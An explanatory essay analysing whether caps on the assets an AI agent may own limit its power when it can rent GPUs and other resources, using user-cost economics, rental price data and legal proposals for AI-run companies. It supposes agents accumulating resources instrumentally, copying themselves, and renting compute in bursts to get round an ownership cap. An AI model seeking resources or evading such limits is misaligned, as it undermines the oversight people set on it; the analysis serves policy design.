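# Whether ownership caps constrain AI agents that can rent what they need

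## What an ownership cap on an AI agent limits

An ownership cap limits the assets an AI agent may hold at any moment, whether or not it uses them. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. It can write code, place orders, open accounts and pay bills. People who worry about what an agent might do with a great deal of money or machinery could limit how much of either it may own, but the agent can often rent what it is not allowed to own.

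Suppose a rule forbids an AI agent to own more than ten GPUs, the graphics processors that run most AI models. The agent could still rent a thousand from a cloud provider for four hours without breaking the rule, and during that time it could use a hundred times as many GPUs as it is allowed to own. It could hire labour, warehouse space or legal advice in much the same way. How much the cap still matters then depends on what hiring costs and on how much suppliers are able and willing to hire out to an AI agent.

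### Why anyone would cap an agent's holdings

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) bases a proposal for the legal treatment of AI agents on what it calls the "resource constraint thesis", which builds on the observation that resources help with almost any goal. The paper defines an agent as something that behaves in ways that promote particular goals. An agent that runs a vending machine needs stock to sell, and every agent needs compute, meaning processing power, to run at all. More compute also makes an agent more capable, since it can run more copies of itself, with more memory and longer chains of reasoning. Extra food, by contrast, can add only so much to a person's brainpower. Because agents need resources, whoever controls an agent's resources has leverage over what it does. This requires only that the agent act as a competent planner would, avoiding actions that would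 leave it without resources, and not that it want or fear anything.

The thesis extends instrumental convergence, an older idea associated with Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom, which holds that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek the same intermediate things, including resources. If that is right, a regulator can worry about how much an agent has accumulated without knowing its goals. Holdings are also easier to measure than goals, because an inspector can count GPUs and look up a bank balance, but nobody can reliably read an agent's intentions from the billions of numbers that make up a model.

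Arbel and colleagues come close to proposing such a cap. They consider the objection that AI-run companies might gather so much of the economy that people lose control of it, and among the remedies open to voters they mention licences that tie the size of an AI-run corporation to its record of trustworthiness. They do not say how size would be measured. The most obvious measure is assets, which would make the licence an ownership cap that rises with good behaviour, but "size" could also mean turnover or computing power.

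Another reason to limit an agent's holdings is to protect its owner from losing money. Arbel and colleagues expect people to trust agents only up to a point and to set aside a separate portion of their property for the agent to work with. If an agent's account holds $500 and the agent cannot borrow, a foolish purchase costs its owner at most $500. A cap can limit the owner's losses in this way whether or not the agent rents things, but renting threatens the cap's other purpose of limiting the agent's power.

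The resource constraint thesis is an argument, not an experimental finding, though its central claim, that no program runs without a computer, is close to a truism. That claim concerns access rather than ownership, since a model runs as well on a rented chip as on one its operator bought. Arbel and colleagues at one point move from the need for resources to the stronger conclusion that agents must "hold and use property". Yet the failed company they then describe has run out of money and so can no longer hire labour or buy compute. It needed to hold only money, and could obtain the rest as it went along. The thesis therefore gives a good reason to limit what an agent can access, but a reason to limit what it owns only to the extent that access and ownership go together.

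### Owning, possessing and using

Owning a thing means having legal title to it, which includes the right to sell it, to keep others from using it, and to keep whatever value it has left at the end. Possessing it means having physical control of it, and using it means getting its services. Someone who buys a car and drives it does all three. If they rent the car for a weekend instead, they possess and use it, but the rental firm keeps the title. A cloud computing customer only uses the machine, sending instructions and getting results back while it stays in the provider's building. In the opening case, the agent used a thousand GPUs that it neither owned nor possessed.

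The same separation arises in property law when the AI program itself is in dispute. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) asks who should get a self-running program whose owner nobody can trace. If the program sits on a physical server that one person or firm uses exclusively, he favours accession, the doctrine that assigns a thing by its connection to other property. If it sits in the cloud, on servers owned by a large host such as Microsoft Azure, he would generally give it to the first party that gains decrypted access and takes custody, so the host's title to the hardware does not settle who should own the software running on it.

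Fagan also imagines an automated newsletter, in which a program gathers articles from the web, mails them to subscribers and handles the payments. If every record of its ownership disappeared, the newsletter would still go out. Fagan's concern is that tax authorities would have nobody to bill, but the example also poses a problem for regulating holdings, because the program works the same without a recorded owner. Elsewhere he discusses a bot that takes payments, pays its own server and software-access fees, and puts money into developing further capabilities. Such a bot would need to own almost nothing except its cash.

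Owning still has advantages over renting. An owner can keep using a machine without anyone's consent, whereas a provider can raise its price, decline to renew, or ask who the customer is. Renting may also cost more than owning; the difference between the rental price and an owner's cost of using the same asset is the rental premium. An agent pushed from owning into renting therefore gives something up even when renting is easy. Whether it gives up enough to change its plans depends on prices and supply, not on how ownership is defined.

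### Counting the same machine under three caps

Ten GPUs is a stock, an amount held at a moment, whereas work done is a flow, an amount per period. Computing work is usually measured in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. The thousand rented GPUs delivered 4,000 GPU-hours in an afternoon. Ten GPUs running day and night would take 400 hours, or nearly seventeen days, to deliver the same amount.

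For an agent that can use only what it owns, a limit on the stock is also a limit on the flow, since ten GPUs cannot supply more than 240 GPU-hours in a day. Hiring breaks the link. Write *K* for the number of GPUs the agent owns, *R* for the GPU-hours it hires in a day, and *H* for the GPU-hours it uses that day. Then

*H* ≤ 24*K* + *R*.

An ownership cap holds down *K* and leaves *R* alone.

Two other kinds of limit apply directly to flows. A spending cap limits the money an agent may pay out in a given period. A use cap limits the physical quantity it may use in a given period, such as GPU-hours, whoever owns the machines. Suppose one of the thousand GPUs rents for $3 an hour or sells for $30,000. It counts toward the three caps as follows.

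| Kind of cap | The agent rents the GPU for four hours | The agent buys the GPU and runs it for four hours |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership cap | 0 GPUs | 1 GPU |
| Spending cap | $12 | $30,000 in the month of purchase, plus electricity |
| Use cap | 4 GPU-hours | 4 GPU-hours |

Only the use cap treats a rented GPU and a purchased one the same. Under the spending cap, the purchase counts heavily in the month it is made and barely at all afterward, although the machine may run for years. The ownership cap does not count the rented GPU at all.

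The afternoon's job used 4,000 GPU-hours and cost $12,000, but it didn't require the agent to own any GPUs. A spending cap of $10,000 a month or a use cap of 3,000 GPU-hours would have stopped it, though setting such limits well is hard. Lowering the ownership cap from ten GPUs to zero would have taken away the ten the agent owned but none of the thousand it rented. If the agent can rent replacements for those ten on equal terms, it loses nothing under the cap, and the cap's shadow price (the agent's gain from a cap one unit higher) is zero.

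The effect of an ownership cap depends largely on which assets it counts. An agent that must pay $12,000 up front for a rental has to hold $12,000 first, so a cap that includes money can restrict renting where a cap on GPUs alone cannot. The rental contract is arguably an asset too. Arbel and colleagues count rights among an agent's resources, such as a licence to operate heavy machinery or permission to use a trademark, and a right to use a thousand GPUs until six o'clock would seem to belong in the same category. A cap that counted such rights would cover the rental, but it would then be closer to a limit on how much the agent may use at one time than to a limit on ownership in the ordinary sense.

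The controls that Arbel and colleagues describe in most detail mostly limit payments and commitments. One copy of an assistant might have authority to approve purchases up to $100. A public registry might show that an agent can commit its company to at most $10,000, can deal only in certain classes of asset, or loses its authority after a certain date. A supplier would check the registry before agreeing to a deal and refuse if the agent lacked the authority to make it. This check can apply to rentals as easily as to sales, provided suppliers carry it out.

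### Whose holdings the cap would count

Saying that an agent owns ten GPUs is, for now, shorthand. Salib and Goldstein write in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and are themselves the property of the companies that create them. They argue that advanced AI systems should be able to hold property, make contracts and bring basic claims for injury, on the theory that parties who can trade have less reason to fight. In one bargain they imagine, an AI works in return for a promise of computing power, which would let it use machines without owning them.

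Until the law changes, a cap on an agent's holdings has to apply to something that a person or company owns and the agent operates, such as a bank account, a digital wallet or a firm. Here too, control of an asset can be separate from legal title to it. Fagan cites the legal scholar Shawn Bayern's point that accounts could transact with one another using only a passcode, and would not need the name of a person or legal entity to function. An inspector who searched for assets by owner's name could miss such an account.

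A cap also needs a definite holder to apply to. In an example from Arbel and colleagues, an assistant asked to speed up a home internet connection starts seventeen copies of itself. If the original and each copy had their own allowance of ten GPUs, the group could own 180. Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a registered company that is owned by identifiable humans, run by AIs, and able to hold property in its own name. A cap would then apply to the company, however many programs act for it. Someone could still found more companies, but Arbel and colleagues expect the cost of registering and funding each one to discourage this.

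Two governments proposed company forms along these lines in 2026. Argentine law currently requires a company to have members who are either people or entities that people represent, as El Cronista explained. On 29 May the government sent Congress a bill to change the companies law. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law*, a firm could do business through AI agents with no employees if it put "Automated" in its name. Such an entity could hold assets and sign contracts, and human shareholders would be optional. However, The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) noted that the most autonomous version would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. A Senate committee took the bill up again in August (Ybarra,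 *Senado*, 2026).

Delaware has proposed a new legal entity called an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) describe the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. Both advocate it; Nay runs Norm Ai, the firm leading the work on the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. An AI agent would manage the company's daily affairs, and the company could hold and dispose of property and take on obligations at the agent's direction. It would have a single member, a person or another entity, with a duty to keep it adequately funded. AICs could operate only inside a supervised trial that ends after 30 months. In late October the chairman of the US House Oversight Committee asked the state's governor for documents about the plan (TechSpot, 2026, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run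 companies*). The law was still only a proposal in mid-November (Quinn, 2026, *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*).

Unlike an ownership cap, Delaware's capital requirement sets a minimum on what the company holds, and its purpose is to cover liability. President Javier Milei's office made the same case for the Argentine bill in Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026), arguing that a company with legal personality has a net worth that a person cheated by an AI can claim against. A company that owns little and rents the rest has little for a court to seize, so a low cap could reduce what injured people recover while barely changing the company's daily operations. That would be a bad result unless the cap also limited what the agent can do, and not only who owns the assets it uses.

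## How rental prices determine whether the cap binds

A cap binds when the agent would own more without it. The argument that renting makes an ownership cap nearly useless has four premises:

1. What an agent can do depends on the resources it uses, not on the resources it owns.
2. A hired unit of a resource does the same work as an owned one.
3. The agent can hire as many units as it needs.
4. Hiring costs little more than owning.

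If all four premises are true, the cap changes little about what the agent can do. No published work seems to make the whole argument for AI agents, but economists worked out most of its parts decades ago for ordinary firms choosing between buying and renting machines. Premises 3 and 4 are empirical, and whether they hold can depend on how much the agent needs and when. An agent may easily find ten GPUs to rent but be unable to find ten thousand, and a rent that was close to the cost of owning in July may be nearly three times that cost by November.

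### Whether a hired machine is as good as an owned one

Premise 1, that ability depends on use, is a standard assumption in the economics of production. *The Theory of Investment Behavior* (Jorgenson 1967) describes a firm whose output at any moment depends on the labour and "capital services" it uses at that moment. Capital services are the work that machines do, as distinct from the machines themselves. A firm that owns its machines supplies these services to itself, and a firm that rents buys them from someone else. *The Measurement of Capital* compares renting machines with employing people: if firms rented all their capital, its price and quantity could be observed in the rental market, much as those of work are in the labour market. Not owning its workers doesn't reduce the work an employer gets from them.

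Jorgenson assumed this picture without testing it. He pointed out that a theory could relate output directly to purchases of machines, without mentioning services. He also assumed that machines bought at different times are perfect substitutes, which he called "highly restrictive". His main defense of this assumption was that it simplified the theory. The picture has better support for computing, because a program needs access to chips but doesn't need to own them.

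Some abilities come from ownership itself. An owner can pledge a machine as security for a loan, or count on having it in five years, which might matter a good deal to an agent with long-term plans. Premise 1 is therefore safest as the claim that what an agent can do today depends on what it can use today. A cap that doesn't reduce what the agent can do today could still reduce what it can count on having later.

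Premise 2, that a rented unit works as well as an owned one, also looks close to true for GPUs. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes for its economic simulation that "anyone can rent broadly similar accelerators" (GPUs and similar chips), though the service around the chip can differ even when the chip is the same. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by Ornn, a company that tracks GPU rents, describes popular open models that were each offered for rent by 18 to 22 providers in September 2026. The most expensive provider charged 1.8 to 5.6 times as much as the cheapest for the same model. Ornn warns against treating these offers as interchangeable, because some providers run compressed versions of a model, some are less reliable, and switching between them costs money.

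Ferreira (2026), in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*, reported prices of up to $3.4 million for servers that the United States does not allow Nvidia to export to China, five to six times what they cost in America. Some buyers may therefore prefer owning to renting, since people who could freely rent the same machines abroad, and were just as happy with rented ones, would have little reason to pay so much. But some of these buyers may be unable to rent, in which case premise 3 is the one that fails for them.

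Small failures of premise 2 do not defeat the argument, because they have the same effect as a higher rent. If a rented GPU does only nine-tenths of the work of an owned one, a rent of $2.70 an hour is effectively $3.00. The argument then depends on how this effective rent compares with the cost of owning.

### What it costs to own a machine for an hour

Comparing the two means turning the purchase price of a machine into a price per hour. Economists call the result the user cost: what it costs an owner to use an asset for one period. Suppose a buyer pays *q* for a machine, uses it for a year and then sells it. The money could have earned interest at a rate *i*, so the buyer gives up *iq*. The machine wears out or becomes outdated by a fraction *δ*, which takes *δq* off the resale price. If the market price of such machines rises by Δ*q* over the year, the buyer gets that much back. Leaving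 running costs aside, the user cost *c* is

*c* = *q*(*i* + *δ*) − Δ*q*.

Jorgenson reached this formula from the other end. He reasoned that the price of a machine bought at time *s* should equal the present value of all the services it will go on to provide, which shrink as it wears out:

*q*(*s*) = ∫ exp(−(*i* + *δ*)(*t* − *s*)) *c*(*t*) d*t*, for *t* from *s* onward.

Differentiating with respect to *s* gives d*q*/d*s* = (*i* + *δ*)*q* − *c*, and rearranging gives the user cost again, with d*q*/d*s* in place of Δ*q*. A firm that owns its machines pays no rent on them, but it should treat *c* as their rent when deciding how many to have. A cloud provider's price normally covers electricity and upkeep as well, so a fair comparison adds those to *c*.

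In a market without taxes or frictions, the rent would equal the user cost. *The Hall-Jorgenson Model of Investment* explains that this is because an investor must be indifferent between leaving money in the bank and using it to buy a machine, rent it out and resell it. If rents were higher than the user cost, investors would buy more machines to rent out until rents fell. The rental premium would be zero, premise 4 would hold exactly, and no agent would lose anything under an ownership cap. Real providers also have to cover idle machines and staff and make some profit, and when GPUs are scarce they can charge well above their costs until new supply arrives.

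The GPU in the earlier example sells for $30,000. With interest at 8%, depreciation at 25% a year, and no change in the price of new GPUs, owning it costs $2,400 plus $7,500, or $9,900 a year. That is $1.13 for each of the year's 8,760 hours. Running costs of $0.50 an hour bring the user cost to $1.63 an hour in constant use. If the same GPU rents for $2.88 an hour, the rental premium is $1.25 an hour.

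These figures are illustrative but close to real ones. For Nvidia's H100, a GPU released in 2022, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported mid-October prices of $2.74 an hour for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised rates. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) estimates the owner's cost from scenarios rather than any supplier's accounts. It spreads the cost of a $285,000 server with eight GPUs over five years at 9.33% interest, then adds networking, operations and hosting. Before most of the energy bill, the cost is $2.40 per busy GPU-hour at 70% utilisation, which implies about $1.70 in constant use.

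Depreciation is the least certain input. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) defines it as the rate at which an asset's rental value falls with age, and describes a public dispute between investors and the firms that write their chips off over five or six years. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) uses three years and leaves out interest. Spreading the $30,000 evenly over six years would lower the user cost in the example to $1.34, while three years would raise it to $1.92. Old chips have lasted better than many people expected. According to Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*, one cloud company has rental contracts for its A100s, a 2020 design, that run into 2029.

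GPU prices can also rise. MPAK (2026), in *Доходность выше, чем у Bitcoin. ИИ-ускорители Nvidia B200 сейчас продаются дороже*, reported in September that B200s, a newer Nvidia model, were selling for more than at their launch a year before. 金融界's *新数据显示英伟达B200二手残值达首发价158%* (2026) gave the data firm Silicon Data's estimate, 158% of the launch price. Someone who bought at launch and sold a year later would have made a profit even after paying interest. Only expected gains can affect the decision to buy. Jorgenson and Siebert (1968), in *Optimal Capital Accumulation and Corporate Investment Behavior*, fitted their model of corporate investment both with and without price gains, in case firms regard such gains as temporary. An agent that expected GPU prices to rise would lose an investment profit under an ownership cap, in addition to any inconvenience in getting its work done.

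### How busy the machine has to be

An owner pays interest and depreciation during idle hours as well as busy ones, while a renter can stop paying. If the agent uses its GPU for a fraction *u* of the time, and running costs arise only when the GPU is busy, each hour of use costs

$1.13/*u* + $0.50.

Owning the GPU costs $1.13 per hour whether or not it is used, plus $0.50 in running costs for each hour of use, for a total of $1.63 per hour at full use. If the GPU is busy for a fraction *u* of the time, each hour of use costs $1.13/*u* + $0.50. This equals the $2.88 hourly rent when *u* = 1.13/(2.88 − 0.50), or about 47%. An agent that would use the GPU less than this saves money by renting, so an ownership cap doesn't constrain it. The break-even point is higher if running costs continue through idle hours, as a monthly hosting fee does. If the whole $1.63 is payable around the clock, the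 break-even point is 57%.

Light users can be far below the level of use at which buying becomes cheaper than renting. *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026) compared buying an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card, with paying a cloud service per token, the small chunk of text such services use to measure usage. At one million tokens a day, the card would take 8,772 days, or 24 years, to pay for itself. At thirty million a day, it would take less than ten months.

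*Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) found a similar effect when it priced one developer's use of a coding agent. A hosted service cost $8,785 a month. Four B200 GPUs reserved for that developer alone cost $10,752, because they stood idle much of the time, while a share of the same four GPUs cost $2,560. For a hundred developers, sharing would cost an estimated $256,000 a month, against $879,000 for the hosted service. An ownership cap would therefore matter more to an agent that has steady work for its GPUs, or other users to share them with, than to one that needs a GPU only occasionally.

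### The gain from owning one more unit

Let *K* now be the total number of GPUs the agent uses, owned and rented, and let *v*(*K*) be their value to the agent per hour. The agent may own at most *O* GPUs, at a user cost of *c* each, and can rent the rest at *r* each. When the agent already uses *K* GPUs, one more is worth *v*′(*K*), which falls as *K* grows because a sensible agent gives its first GPUs the most valuable work.

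Suppose that renting a GPU costs more than owning one and the agent already owns as many as the cap allows. If another GPU would be worth less to the agent than *c*, it would not buy one even if allowed, so the shadow price is zero. If another would be worth more than *c* but less than *r*, the agent would buy one if allowed but will not rent one. The shadow price is then *v*′(*O*) − *c*, the agent's gain from raising the cap by one.

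If one more would be worth more than *r*, the agent is already renting, and it keeps adding GPUs until the last is worth just *r*. Raising the cap now lets it replace a rented GPU with an owned one, which saves *r* − *c* and adds nothing to the number it uses. A single formula covers all of these cases:

shadow price = max(0, min(*v*′(*O*), *r*) − *c*).

The inner term, min(*v*′(*O*), *r*), is what the agent loses by not owning one more GPU. This is either the value of the work that GPU would have done or the rent on a substitute, whichever is less. Subtracting *c* accounts for the cost of owning the GPU. The formula takes the maximum with zero because an agent can always leave part of its allowance unused, as it would if renting were cheaper than owning.

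Without a rental market, *r* drops out and the shadow price is max(0, *v*′(*O*) − *c*), which has no upper limit. An agent with very valuable work and few GPUs would gain a great deal from owning one more. Once it can rent, it never gains more than the rental premium, *r* − *c*, from owning one more, however valuable its work. This holds as long as the rental price doesn't depend on how many GPUs the agent rents (a large renter may push it up), the provider doesn't take GPUs back mid-job, and renting has no fixed costs of its own.

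### Paying more and using less

A cap can bind in two senses. It can cost the agent something, which is what a positive shadow price means, or it can reduce the resources the agent uses. A regulator who wants to limit what an agent can do cares mainly about the reduction in use. The cost may matter too, but an agent that pays more and uses the same resources is no less capable in the short run.

How far use falls depends on the price elasticity of demand. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work* (2026) gives the usual definition, in which a small price cut of *x*% raises the quantity demanded by the elasticity times *x*%. If the elasticity is 1 at every price, quantity is inversely proportional to price and total spending stays the same. Moving from owning everything at $1.63 to renting everything at $2.88 then cuts use by about 43%, to 1.63/2.88 of its previous level. If the elasticity is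 0.5 at every price, the remaining share is the square root of that fraction, and use falls by about 25%.

In this example, an agent would own a hundred GPUs, all in constant use, if there were no cap. Its elasticity is 1, and the cap is ten GPUs.

| Situation | GPUs in use | Shadow price per hour |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100 | $0 |
| Cap of ten, renting at $2.88 | 57 | $1.25 |
| Cap of ten, no renting | 10 | $14.67 |

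Renting replaces 47 of the 90 GPUs that the cap would otherwise remove. But the agent still works with 43% fewer GPUs than it would use without the cap, which is hard to call a small effect. The existence of a rental market is not enough to show that the cap limits little. That conclusion also requires premise 4, which does not hold when rent is 77% above the user cost.

The agent in the table would use 57 GPUs whether the cap were ten, fifty or zero, because in each case it rents until the last GPU is worth $2.88. Lowering the cap from 100 to 57 reduces the agent's use, but lowering it further only raises the agent's bill. A regulator therefore could not use an ownership cap to hold this agent to twenty GPUs.

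With an elasticity of 0.5 instead, the agent would use 75 GPUs if it had to rent them all, and its spending would rise by a third, from $163 to $217 an hour. An agent with urgent work mostly pays more, while one with many marginal projects mostly cuts back on work.

Estimates of the elasticity vary, and none measures AI agents renting GPUs. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary short-run elasticities just above 1, using data from OpenRouter and Microsoft Azure, two services through which customers pay to use language models. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (2026) assumes much lower values for AI computing, between 0.2 and 0.7, on the ground that computing is a small part of what AI services are worth. With elasticities in that range, use would fall by 11% to 33% at the prices in the example. *The Economics of Proof-of-Useful-Work*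 expects the elasticity of demand for running AI models to be above 1, since lower prices make new uses worthwhile.

The disagreement may partly reflect different users. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) describes small developers building prototypes as very sensitive to price, and users who need continuous real-time answers, such as self-driving cars, as hardly sensitive. An agent could resemble either, depending on its task.

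The 43% figure is also based on the assumption that an agent with a hundred GPUs would use them all itself. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026) points out that large cloud companies must divide their machines between their own AI work and paying customers, so the rental price marks the value of the last GPU-hour they keep for themselves. An uncapped agent that could rent out its spare GPUs would face the same choice. If it could get $2.40 an hour for them, the H100 price that the paper uses, it would not use a GPU itself for work worth only $1.63. It would therefore already use fewer GPUs itself, and the cap would reduce its own use by about 17% rather than 43%. The rest of the cap's effect would be lost rental income.

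### The premium in recent prices

The rental premium varies widely by machine and by month. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) quotes $600,000 for a system of eight B200s, or $75,000 per GPU including its share of the other equipment. With the same interest, depreciation and running costs as before, the user cost is about $3.33 an hour. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* put on-demand rents for a B200 at $3.70 to $5.90 in June and July 2026 and used $4.00 in its calculations. By 28 November, EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200's rent at $9.52.

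Complete racks were already expensive to rent in 2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) estimates that a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs costs $4.5 million, including its share of the data centre, and $190,000 a year to run. In October 2025, three cloud companies advertised such racks at prices from $756 an hour, or $10.50 per GPU. By the paper's calculation, rental income at those prices would cover the cost of a rack in about a year.

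| Machine and date | User cost per hour | Rent per hour | Rental premium | Break-even utilisation | Fall in use if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative $30,000 GPU | $1.63 | $2.88 | $1.25 | 47% | 43% |
| B200, June–July 2026 | $3.33 | $4.00 | $0.67 | 81% | 17% |
| B200, late November 2026 | $3.33 | $9.52 | $6.19 | 31% | 65% |
| GPU in a 72-GPU rack, October 2025 | $2.66 | $10.50 | $7.84 | 23% | 75% |

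An agent that wanted the same machine under the same ownership cap would have lost about a sixth of its use in early summer and almost two-thirds by the end of November. The comparison is rough because the two B200 rents come from different measures and the purchase price may also have risen over those months, which would make the November user cost higher than $3.33 and the gap narrower. But these problems are unlikely to explain the whole November premium. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the five-year cost of owning and running eight B300s, the B200's successor, at $1.013 million, or about $2.89 per GPU-hour if they are never idle. EconoTimes reported that the B300 rented for $10.85.

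Rents for older chips also change quickly. 정 (2026) reported in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* that the H100's hourly rent rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to 7 September. With a user cost of $1.63 and an elasticity of 1, that rise would have increased the fall in use from 39% to 50%.

Longer contracts are much cheaper. Ornn estimates that an H100 rents for about 60% as much on a five-year contract as on a one-month contract. The same discount would lower the $2.88 rent to $1.72, nine cents above the user cost, and an agent renting at that price would cut its use by about 5%. Ornn cautions that these are analysts' estimates, not prices anyone has offered. A five-year renter also has to pay for idle hours, much as an owner does, and a cap that counted long leases as assets would apply to the contract. Still, an agent with steady work and a supplier that trusts it could avoid most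 of the premium.

### An agent that ignores the price

All of this assumes that the agent weighs costs against benefits, but an AI agent might not. Given a goal and a bank account, it might rent every GPU it can get without considering whether the last one is worth $2.88. In the model, such an agent values one more GPU above the rent however many it already uses, so a higher price never makes it stop. If people worry about ownership caps because an agent might pursue its goal single-mindedly, they have this kind of agent in mind, and the argument from elasticity doesn't seem to apply to it.

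However, it cannot spend money it does not have. With a budget of *B* dollars an hour, the agent can run at most

*K* = *O* + (*B* − *cO*)/*r*

A tighter cap always reduces the number of GPUs run by an agent that ignores cost and spends its whole budget on GPUs, provided it has enough money to use its whole allowance of owned ones. With $163 an hour, it could run a hundred GPUs at $1.63 each if it could own them all and spread the purchase price over time. Under a cap of zero it can rent 57, the same 43% fall as before, because an agent that always spends a fixed sum has an elasticity of 1. Under a cap of ten it can run 61, since each extra GPU it may own frees enough money to run another 0.43 of a GPU. Tightening the cap from fifty to zero makes this agent run about 22 fewer GPUs but doesn't change the careful agent's use.

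This reply is weaker if the budget can grow. Suppose each GPU earns the agent $4 an hour, leaving a profit of $2.37 if the GPU is owned and $1.12 if it is rented. An agent that has to rent and reinvests its profits still expands, but less than half as fast as one that can own. If each GPU earns only $2 an hour, only owning is profitable, and the cap stops the expansion altogether. An owner can undo the limit more directly by raising the agent's budget from $163 to $288 an hour, which lets an agent that may own nothing rent all hundred GPUs.

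## Short bursts of hired capacity and caps on cash

For a short time, an agent can rent far more GPUs than it could buy with the same money. At the illustrative prices, $30,000 buys either one GPU or about 10,400 GPU-hours of rental at $2.88 an hour. The agent could use those hours to run one GPU for 434 days or, if suppliers have enough free, 10,400 GPUs for an hour. An agent that buys still has its GPU after 434 days but can use only one at a time. Buying 10,400 GPUs would cost $312 million, so an agent that needed them for an hour would rent them whether or not a cap applied.

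When cloud computing was new, Armbrust, Fox and colleagues (2009) noted in *Above the Clouds* that 1,000 servers for one hour on Amazon's service cost the same as one server for 1,000 hours. They called this property "cost associativity", and it means that finishing a job sooner by renting more servers costs nothing extra. In their example, Peter Harkins, an engineer at *The Washington Post*, used 200 rented servers to convert 17,481 pages of Hillary Clinton's travel documents into a more web-friendly form. He finished within nine hours of the documents' release. The job took 1,407 server-hours, so a single server would have needed almost two months.

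Physicists rented on a much larger scale in November 2019, when a team running simulations for IceCube, a neutrino detector in the ice at the South Pole, hired all the GPUs it could get from Amazon, Microsoft and Google for about two hours. At the peak it had about 51,000 GPUs, which for this task delivered almost 90% of the performance of Summit, then the top-ranked supercomputer, according to Zverina in *SDSC, Wisconsin University IceCube Center Conduct GPU Cloudburst Experiment*. HPCwire reported that the team expected to spend $120,000 to $150,000 that day, which would buy four or five GPUs at the illustrative price. A later run sustained 15,000 GPUs, with about half the computing power of the first, according to UC San Diego.

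Frank Würthwein, who led the 2019 experiment, told HPCwire that he did not expect such bursts to become routine, because of their cost. But even a single burst may give a regulator reason to worry, if an afternoon is long enough for the agent to do what the cap was meant to prevent.

### Which tasks gain from a burst

A burst of hired capacity helps when the work divides into pieces that do not depend on one another. IceCube's simulations divided well because each job took only 15 to 30 minutes and none had to wait for the others. An agent could likewise split up a search for a promising drug molecule, or check ten thousand programs for a flaw, across many machines. It could also run thousands of copies of itself, each serving a different customer.

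Short training runs can also benefit from rented capacity. *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) describes a cloud service that gave particle physicists up to 200 GPUs whenever they had training jobs waiting. Each round of training would have taken weeks or months on a small number of GPUs, and if hundreds had been purchased, they would have sat idle for most of the year. An agent that rents GPUs for training also keeps the trained model after returning them, and a cap on GPUs does not count the model because it is a file.

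The length of each job limits how much time a burst can save. *Total cost of ownership and evaluation of Google cloud resources* (2024) reports a test for ATLAS, an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider, that reached 100,000 running job slots within one to two hours. The test processed 50 million simulated events within a day, using about $23,000 of computing at list prices. Each job took six to eight hours, so extra machines could not have finished the work in less time unless the team had split the jobs into smaller ones.

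Some work has to happen in sequence. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, illustrate this with Sudoku. In an easy puzzle a solver can fill in many squares independently, but in a hard one each square depends on others, and extra processors don't help. Amdahl's law gives the limit. If a fraction *s* of a job must run in sequence, *n* machines speed it up by a factor of

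1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*),

which never exceeds 1/*s*. Suppose a job needs 10,400 GPU-hours and just 1% of it is sequential. The sequential part takes 104 hours on one GPU, however many others are available. With 10,400 GPUs the job takes about 105 hours instead of one, and with 1,000 GPUs it takes about 114, so the last 9,400 machines save only nine hours.

A short burst of hired capacity may still help an agent doing intellectual work, even though Liu and colleagues argue that mathematical reasoning and decisions made in sequence are inherently serial. Their classification concerns the general case of a problem, and they acknowledge that a parallel method may handle most of the instances that come up in practice, or give a good enough approximate answer.

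In experiments, teams of AI agents have done much better than single agents on some tasks and much worse on others. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams in 260 configurations, giving both the same total amount of computing. Holding computing equal makes the comparison relevant to cost associativity, in which a renter pays the same whether it uses its GPU-hours one after another or all at once. On financial analysis, which divides easily, a centrally coordinated team did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step constrained the next, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. Teams whose members worked independently also multiplied errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a central coordinator. These results are for models available in 2025, and newer ones may coordinate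 better. They also concern teams working on a single task, whereas an agent with thousands of unrelated tasks has much less to coordinate.

A short burst of rented capacity doesn't help a service that must run for years. An agent that answers customers' questions day and night for three years needs one GPU for about 26,000 hours, and it couldn't use 26,000 GPUs for one hour instead. Owning can be much cheaper than renting for this kind of work, but only if the need lasts.

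### Renting when the length of need is unknown

Computer scientists study this choice as the ski rental problem. *On Capital Investment* (Azar, Bartal and colleagues, 1999) credits the problem to Rudolph. A skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for *s* dollars, but does not know how many days of skiing, *d*, lie ahead. A skier who knew *d* would pay the smaller of *d* and *s* dollars. The problem is to find a rule for when to buy that never costs much more than that.

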